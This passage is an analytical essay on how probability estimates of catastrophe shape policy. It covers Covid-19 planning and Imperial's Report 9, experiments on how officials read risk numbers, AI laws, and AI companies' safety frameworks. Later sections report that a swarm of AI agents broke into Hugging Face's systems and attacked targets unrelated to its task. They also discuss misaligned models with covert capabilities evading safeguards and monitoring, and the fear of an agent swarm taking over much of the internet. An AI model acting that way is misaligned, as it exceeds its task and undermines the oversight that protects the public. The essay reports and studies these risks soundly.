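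Hallett agrees with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the government's methods in 2021, that likelihood should count for less when deciding what to prepare for. Likelihood is hard to estimate, and unlikely disasters can still be ruinous. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, objected that the government couldn't plan for everything and that her staff had no capacity for many pandemic scenarios. Planners with limited resources have to judge likelihood to some extent. But they need less precision if they invest in capabilities that would help in many emergencies, as Whitty and Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended. A testing system can be worth its cost even if each disease it might be used against is unlikely.

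Ministers also could not use the rating to decide how much to spend on preparation. Covid-19 is expected to cost the British government more than £376 billion. If there were a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that expensive, and better preparation would cut the cost by a tenth, the preparation would be worth up to £376 million a year before counting any lives saved. The assessment included estimates of likelihood and harm, but not of how much preparation would reduce the harm.

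### What Report 9 compared

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London supplied estimates of that kind for Covid-19 in *Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020. Their model simulated individual people who could infect others at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. They kept the virus and the population the same and changed only the policy, just as climate modellers compare emissions scenarios. In their central case, each infected person initially infected 2.4 others, and 0.9% of infected people died.

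"Mitigation" meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it. The most effective version combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and reducing the social contacts of people over 70. "Suppression" meant pushing infections down to a low level and keeping them there. The strongest version added population-wide distancing and school and university closures. These two measures would start whenever weekly new intensive-care cases passed a set threshold and stop when those cases fell to a quarter of it.

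| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Most effective mitigation | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Strongest suppression over two years, triggered at 400 intensive-care cases a week | 39,000 | no comparable total |

The difference between mitigation and suppression was therefore about 211,000 British lives. This figure was more useful to ministers choosing between the two policies than the 510,000. Triggering suppression earlier would save more people. If each person initially infected 2.6 others, suppression would lead to 48,000 deaths with a trigger of 400 cases a week but 12,000 with a trigger of 60.

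Ferguson and colleagues explicitly left out the economic and ethical consequences, so ministers had an estimate of the deaths each policy would prevent but no comparable estimate of the harm it would do. With a trigger of 400, distancing would be in force about 71% of the time, and the team expected that measures might have to continue until there was a vaccine. The Treasury had never planned for a long lockdown either. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that nobody had thought of it as a possible policy until China imposed one.

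### Whether the model changed British policy

The British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on the day Report 9 came out, and imposed a legal lockdown a week later. The report's figure of 510,000 deaths is unlikely to have frightened ministers into acting, because officials had been working with larger numbers for years, including the 820,000 deaths in the 2019 risk assessment. But officials no longer thought the country had to accept deaths on that scale.

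Publication itself can't have been decisive, because the team had already been advising the government for weeks. The report's argument also depended on hospital data. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had concluded only in the previous few days that Britain needed suppression. Experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimated demand for intensive care, and the National Health Service had become more certain about how far it could expand. Even the best mitigation policy would need at least eight times the available intensive-care beds. The 16 March minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, also attribute the change in its advice to accumulating data, including data on critical care capacity.

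The model and the hospital data are therefore complementary explanations. The model estimated how many patients a policy would produce, and the hospital data showed that this was more than hospitals could manage. Other modelling groups were also advising SAGE, so SAGE might have reached the same conclusion without Imperial, though perhaps later.

Hallett's *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025) examines the decisions of Britain's four governments. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), summarises their response as often "too little, too late". It adds that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett found that a mandatory lockdown was already unavoidable by the time anyone in government first considered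 it. According to modelling she cites, a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

If that is right, ministers had Imperial's comparison for a critical week before they imposed the lockdown. Report 9 helps explain why they abandoned mitigation, but not the timing of the legal lockdown order. Ferguson and colleagues modelled a large reduction in contacts and left open whether advice would be enough to achieve it.

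An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) rejects the 23,000 figure, objecting that Hallett relied on advice from Imperial's models. It cites a review of many studies which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3%. Imperial researchers, by contrast, had estimated that lockdown and other measures saved 470,000 lives in Britain by 4 May 2020 (NIHR Imperial BRC, *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, 2020).

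Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Imperial's estimate attributes the whole fall in transmission to government measures, although many people would have stayed at home without being told to. The 3% figure mostly compares strict rules with recommendations, so it leaves out any effect of the recommendations themselves. On 16 March, ministers needed to know how much a legal order would add to the advice they were already giving, and neither number measures that.

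### Projections and forecasts

Report 9 gave projections, which are estimates of what would happen under a stated policy. A forecast is an estimate of what will actually happen, so making one also requires predicting the policy. Suppose someone in early March had thought Britain had a 10% chance of doing nothing, a 40% chance of choosing mitigation and a 50% chance of choosing suppression. Using the figures in the table, that person would have forecast about 170,000 deaths. That average, like a headline probability, would not have helped anyone choose a policy.

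Imperial's press release, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020), clearly stated that mitigation "might halve deaths" and that stronger measures would be needed. The report itself called the absence of any controls or changes in behaviour unlikely. On 25 March Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told a parliamentary committee that deaths might stay below 20,000 now that Britain had locked down. Some commentators said he had cut his prediction from 500,000. He replied that he had not changed his estimate of how deadly the virus was. Critics have continued to cite the 510,000 figure as a failed prediction, although Britain never followed the policy it assumed.

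The figure of 20,000 was much closer to a forecast, because it was based on the policy Britain had actually adopted. It was too low, as deaths in British hospitals alone passed 20,000 a month later.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Britain had done nothing, but researchers can check the assumptions behind Report 9's projection. An antibody survey by another Imperial team later found that about 0.9% of infected people in England had died in the first wave, the same rate that Report 9 had assumed. Report 9 also assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, which was much less realistic. This probably made its no-action total too high as an estimate of what would have happened without government intervention.

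### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, made this kind of projection routine in the United States. Its organisers give several research teams the same set of scenarios, usually four, and combine the results. One set might pair high or low vaccine uptake with the presence or absence of a new variant, so that officials can compare the two levels of uptake while holding the variant fixed. Using many teams also reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes.

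In a 2023 evaluation of the hub's accuracy, Howerton and colleagues found that its scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them obsolete, so the record of accuracy covers only a few months at a time. During those periods, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the true outcome about as often as they should have.

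In November 2021 the government's vaccine advisers, the same committee that had met about swine flu in 1976, considered the hub's projections before recommending Covid vaccines for children aged 5 to 11. The teams had projected that vaccinating these children would modestly reduce cases, hospital admissions and deaths across the whole population. The committee voted unanimously and also had clinical trial results showing that the vaccine protected children, so it would probably have made the same recommendation without the hub. Within weeks the Omicron variant arrived and spread far faster than the hypothetical new variant in the hub's scenarios.

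## How officials and the public respond to risk numbers

There is no way to test whether the American vaccine advisers would have decided differently without the hub's projections. Experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give similar officials different information about the same decision and compare their choices.

### Words and percentages

Many national security officials describe risks in words such as "likely". They worry that percentages would make guesses look scientific and encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this worry on 407 officials, most of them American military officers, and 1,458 people recruited online. Participants read about fictional operations, such as a raid to free hostages held by Islamic State. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the chances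 of success and harm either in words or in percentages, with 65% in place of "likely" and 80% in place of "very likely". Participants then rated their support for going ahead, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

| Participants | Operations considered | Change in support when the chances were percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | three | −0.10 (not significant) |
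| 199 officials, Air University | one | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | three | −0.45 |

Percentages didn't make any of these groups more willing to act. At Air University, they considerably lowered support for acting and raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1. But officials there read only one version of one operation, and at the National War College the average difference was close to zero. The finding that numbers make people more cautious is therefore well supported for the public but uncertain for officials.

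The percentages may also have changed the meaning of the words they replaced. In the story that the Air University officials read, it was "unlikely" that the raid would hurt civilians, and the researchers translated this as 35%. They also cite research in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Some officials may have become more cautious because 35% sounded more dangerous than "unlikely", not because it was more precise. Budescu's experiments with climate reports had already shown that readers' interpretations can differ greatly from what an author intends.

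In the same experiment, Friedman and colleagues also varied the chances themselves. In the hostage story, for example, the chance that the hostages were in the suspected compound was 50%, 65% or 80%. Participants generally opposed operations with poor odds and supported those with good odds, so different figures led comparable people to different choices. However, these figures were estimates of whether a particular action would work. Participants did not have to decide what to do about a headline probability, or about a gap as small in absolute terms as the one between 0.1% and 3%.

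Percentages caused more problems when people had to produce them. In a second experiment, participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about foreign affairs were true or would come true. Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than those who chose from seven verbal phrases, although the gap fell to 6–8% when the researchers translated the phrases into numbers differently. The officials using percentages were too certain, with estimates that averaged 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for the others. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap in scores, and there was no significant gap among the better half. The problem also seems easy to reduce. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a study with 1,894 participants in which two minutes of training significantly improved the performance of national security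 officials.

### When an estimate may soon change

The same probability can justify different choices, depending on whether it could soon be revised. Suppose there is a 60% chance that hostages are in a compound. A raid would gain 10 units if they are there and lose 12 if they aren't, so its expected gain is 1.2. The commander should order the raid if nobody can learn more, but should wait if a scout could find out by morning whether the hostages are there. Being able to call off a mistaken raid would raise the expected gain to 6, so waiting would be better even if the delay reduced that gain by as much as 4 units.

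Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, illustrate the point with two presidents. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to find out more, but by the following spring they had run out of practical ways to do so, and further delay gave the occupants more time to notice the surveillance or leave. Obama ordered the raid after the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95% and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.

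In 2007, by contrast, analysts were virtually certain that a nuclear reactor in Syria had a military purpose, but George W. Bush chose not to attack it. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so American officials could keep studying it and lose little by waiting. Bush also thought that his policy on pre-emptive strikes required better evidence of an imminent threat. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year. Obama acted on a less certain estimate than Bush had, partly because he had little left to learn.

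Intelligence agencies often use a single "confidence level" to express the reliability of the evidence, the range of views that reasonable people could hold, and how far further study might change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser separate these three. To test whether the distinctions matter to officials, they gave 223 people at the National War College three fictional decisions. In each one, they randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points, along with a short statement about each kind of confidence.

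All four pieces of information affected the officials' answers. The prospect of a revised estimate most affected whether they wanted to wait for more information, as it should. When analysts said their estimate was unlikely to change, disagreement among them raised support for waiting from 4.3 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, but the value of information is a hard way to justify it, since waiting would not resolve the disagreement. The officials may have wanted political cover, or doubted that the estimate was so firm. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn that a survey can't reproduce the pressures of a real decision, so the sizes of these effects may differ in practice.

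Estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on thin evidence and differ enormously, but they may not change much soon. Even the best cruxes in the adversarial collaboration would barely have narrowed the gap between the two sides' estimates by 2030. A government that waited for agreement on the headline probability could therefore wait a long time and learn little. Waiting to learn how well a particular safeguard works is often more promising, since studies can be short. The trial of AI assistance in the laboratory, for instance, took eight weeks.

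### How policymakers respond to evidence

The best evidence that research findings can change real policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute talk on studies of how much more tax people paid after receiving a reminder letter. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters. About 32% of municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending them, and attending the talk raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

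The mayors had learned what effect sending a letter has, and many of them could act on it immediately because letters are cheap. The experiment can't show that the figures persuaded them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a talk recommending letters without giving any evidence might have worked as well. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, learning the result of a study on early childhood programmes changed the average official's estimate of what such a programme would achieve. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates.

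Officials can also misread evidence about what works. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants said what they expected of a programme, saw new results and revised their expectations. They responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Together these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Researchers were no less biased than policymakers. Telling participants how many people a study had included worked better than showing them the equivalent margin of error.

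Ignoring uncertainty would not harm a decision that depends only on the average estimate, but it would lead an official to undervalue the chance to learn more before deciding.

The source of advice matters too. In Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, policymakers chose between hypothetical programmes to raise school enrolment. They would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. Few such programmes have an effect that large, so the expert's recommendation could outweigh a programme's entire estimated effect.

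### Warning the public about extinction

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about either present dangers, such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

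In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than an existential disaster.

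People gave these ratings soon after reading the headlines, and the researchers didn't compare a 1% warning with a 10% one. They also studied individuals, whereas a ministry has a limited budget and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point. It accepts the experiments as evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals, but leaves open whether they divert funding and regulators' attention.

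Greater concern also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and report support for this from message tests with 1,063 people. The team works for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, so it has experience of persuading people but also an interest in the result.

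### Four warnings that reached politicians

The best-known warning about AI contained no probability. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement out in the European Parliament that September.

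The statement's effect on policy is harder to establish. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate treats such risks, describes discussions of AI's existential risks in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of three AI companies six days before the statement came out. The statement therefore can't have introduced him to the subject, though it may have helped him justify the summit or brought more governments to it.

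In late 2023, the hosts of a *New York Times* podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, for her p(doom). She said she had to stay an optimist and suggested about 15%. The remark got press coverage, but nothing links it to a decision by the agency. The commission had begun investigating OpenAI some months earlier over possible harm to consumers. In January 2024 it demanded information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud computing companies over competition concerns. Both actions would have made sense if she had said 1%, because neither required an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

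*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, attracted attention with a story. It describes month by month how companies might automate AI research, and has two endings, in one of which AI kills almost everyone. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, and Vance confirmed this in an interview in May 2025. The interviewer also asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His doubt was about what a pause would achieve, so a higher probability of catastrophe would not have resolved it.

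In July 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement between the major powers. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Axios wrote that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. *AI 2027* may have contributed to that change, but AI systems had also become much more capable since its publication more than a year earlier.

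Later that month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In their letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they wrote of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, but they gave no probability. They also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this helped attract people who disagreed about the danger. One OpenAI employee who signed described a "deadly race", while another, Dean Ball, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

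OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by 28 July, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are evidence of support within the industry, not of a change in government policy. The support had more than one cause, since an OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic about the course the world would take, largely because of the letter, but said he was also responding to other evidence from the previous two months.

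Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too mild. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in the same way. By his reasoning, the bridge should close whichever experts are right. A number in the letter would have made the danger more vivid, but people with such different estimates could hardly have agreed on one.

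### What triggers legal duties

AI laws also avoid catastrophe probabilities. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier" models. Both laws use the amount of training computation as a trigger.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
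| Computation used in training | more than 10²⁵ operations | more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | no threshold | further duties above $500 million a year |
| Harm | serious effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| Required probability of catastrophe | none | none |

Under the European law, a model above the threshold is presumed to be powerful enough to pose systemic risk, though its developer can argue that it isn't. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. Developers must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. In California, developers must publish information about new frontier models and report critical safety incidents.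 Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Both laws include likelihood. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". But neither sets a percentage, so regulators can enforce these duties without deciding whether p(doom) is 1% or 20%. Computation and revenue are poor measures of danger, but a company can calculate them and a court can check them.

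Lawmakers' own estimates may still have influenced their votes, though the legal text can't show whether they did. Newsom's earlier veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, suggests that other considerations mattered too. He objected in 2024 that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Someone with a high p(doom) could have agreed, because the objection was about how much protection the bill would provide.

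### What a single number can reveal

Headline probabilities may improve a debate even if no law depends on them. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says people who discuss AI policy often assume the risk is large enough to matter without stating how large they think it is. A published set of estimates gives them a common reference point. Someone can say they are more worried than the experts or less worried than the superforecasters, and explain what that group has missed.

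Karger compares this with the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. The comparison supports asking the same questions repeatedly to show how opinion changes. But economists soon find out what inflation was, and central banks have models of how interest rates affect it, while forecasters of extinction lack both quick feedback and comparable models. Karger concedes that there is less evidence so far that such judgement-based forecasts are useful, and that policymakers find it easier to rely on analysts who explain how something might happen than on a "black box number".

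The host of Doom Debates, an online show about AI and extinction, thinks that asking people for their probability of catastrophe yields only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer, but he considers that bit important. He accepts that arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time if everyone's estimate were between 10% and 90%, but more than a third of his guests disagree with that range, and some say 0.1%. He found a debate between Dean Ball and the physicist Max Tegmark much easier to follow once Ball had given a figure below 0.1% and Tegmark one above 90%. In his view, their policy differences followed from those numbers.

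The threshold formula supports him for some decisions. If Tegmark and Ball agreed about how well a measure would work, and it was worth taking only when the probability of catastrophe was above 1%, it would be justified on Tegmark's estimate but not on Ball's. Giving a number can also correct a misleading description. Someone who heard only that Khan was an optimist would probably not have guessed that her estimate was 15%. That is five times the AI experts' median for extinction in the 2022 tournament, although she didn't say exactly which outcome she meant.

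Probability estimates explain less about who supports less drastic measures. Ball signed the employees' letter and wrote that it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing AI development in case it became necessary. His estimate may have risen since the debate, but he didn't need a higher one to support the letter. Preparing to slow down is far less disruptive than slowing down, so a much lower probability of catastrophe is enough to justify it.

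People's risk numbers may also predict the policies they support without influencing them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way for people concerned about AI safety to signal their identity and commitment, which resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about astrological signs. If so, people may pick a number that suits their group and take their policies from it too. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as an impression and don't test it, and a very low number could just as easily signal membership in the opposite camp.

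An interviewer could get some evidence of whether people use their estimates to make decisions by also asking what they would support if the estimate were ten times lower or higher. Someone who uses the number this way should be able to name a policy on which their position would change. Someone who would support the same policies either way may be giving the number to signal which side they are on, but may also have good reasons that don't depend on it, as Ball did for signing the letter.

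## What AI companies act on

The leading AI companies have written policies on when they should add safeguards or hold a model back. These policies show more directly than interviews whether a probability of catastrophe plays any part in those decisions. Anthropic's current framework contains no such numerical probability, and neither do the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025. All three rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured AI ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop.

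### Capability thresholds and residual risk

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What would cross it | What a developer should then argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
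| New chemical or biological weapons | AI can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need | Even well-funded teams won't become much more likely to cause one |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI has enough access, autonomy and guile to make a later catastrophe much more likely | AI won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Users, employees, thieves and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

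These thresholds are more concrete than p(doom), but applying them still takes judgement. In one of Anthropic's examples, a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase. The company must also find it plausible that AI caused much of the acceleration. In July it clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

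Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that assesses the risk that remains from each threat once safeguards are in place. The report must also explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Anthropic's policy sets no maximum for the remaining risk, so an outsider can't tell whether they would accept 0.01%, 1% or more.

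OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". Before releasing a model with High capability, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for the model's safety and releases it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests of capabilities and safeguards inform these decisions, but the frameworks don't define "sufficiently" or "acceptable" numerically.

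The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, and all three companies have signed it. For each major risk, they agree to allow a safety margin and to define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, with numerical risk estimates optional. They also agree to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but can do so in words. Companies therefore set their own limits, and regulators can check whether they have done so and stayed within them.

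OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a newer proposal that also uses a measured quantity. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that other proposals are better. They warn that developers could manipulate the measure, though less easily than a written argument that a model is safe.

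### Risk relative to competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise because, it argued, the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, it said, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still recommends strict standards for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

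How much risk a company removes by stopping depends heavily on what the other companies do. Suppose five companies each impose an independent 3% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 14%, and it falls only to about 11.5% if one company stops. Each company could truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, although stopping together would remove it all. If the other four responded by becoming more reckless, one company's decision to stop could even increase the total risk.

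Anthropic calls this argument marginal risk analysis, and its policy places some conditions on using it. If the company decides that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals would impose much of that risk anyway, it must publish a report that includes a comparison with those rivals, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that these reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable. But the policy would not then require the company to stop.

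Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and clearly no rival is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. It may continue if a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. OpenAI's 2025 framework also let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

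A company following such rules could make opposite decisions at the same headline probability. At 20%, for example, it might wait if its nearest rival were a year behind but continue if the rival were only a month behind.

### The reasons behind a rating of "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The first of its argument's eight parts is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious damage unnoticed. Other parts concern whether the models are misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent the harm if they were. The report makes some of these claims with less confidence. For example, it rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned in every setting and nobody knew.

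METR reviewed this part of the report on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

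The reason matters because the next model will be more capable. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, is misaligned enough to try, and gets past the safeguards. The table shows two companies whose current models have the same risk. Each probability is for the case where the conditions to its left are met.

| | Able | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
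| Company A, current model | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Company B, current model | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Company A, next model | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Company B, next model | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.05% |

Both companies could honestly rate their current models as low risk. But once Company A's next model is as capable as Company B's, its risk is 50 times higher. Company A needs better evidence about alignment or stronger safeguards before it trains that model, but its current rating would not show this. METR's review suggests that Anthropic is closer to Company A.

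In its policy, Anthropic accepts that a developer's first argument against sabotage may rely heavily on what its models can't do, but expects monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the models' behaviour to matter more later. The August report also lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If so, the argument from limited capabilities will stop working before there is a good replacement.

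Ratings in words also don't show changes within a category. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The policy does not tie a particular action to that change.

A threshold can matter even when people agree on the risk rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the automated research threshold makes outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted risk report, however low the rating.

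### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. He said no security incident had prompted the decision.

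Other changes suggest that Anthropic is using the delay for these purposes. It moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

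*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had made the general case for slowing down two months earlier, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, during the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

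He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. By 2026 the models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. His argument is about the effect of slowing down, so a person could have put the risk at 25% in both years and still have opposed a pause in 2023 and supported one in 2026.

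In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risks depend on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their models, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

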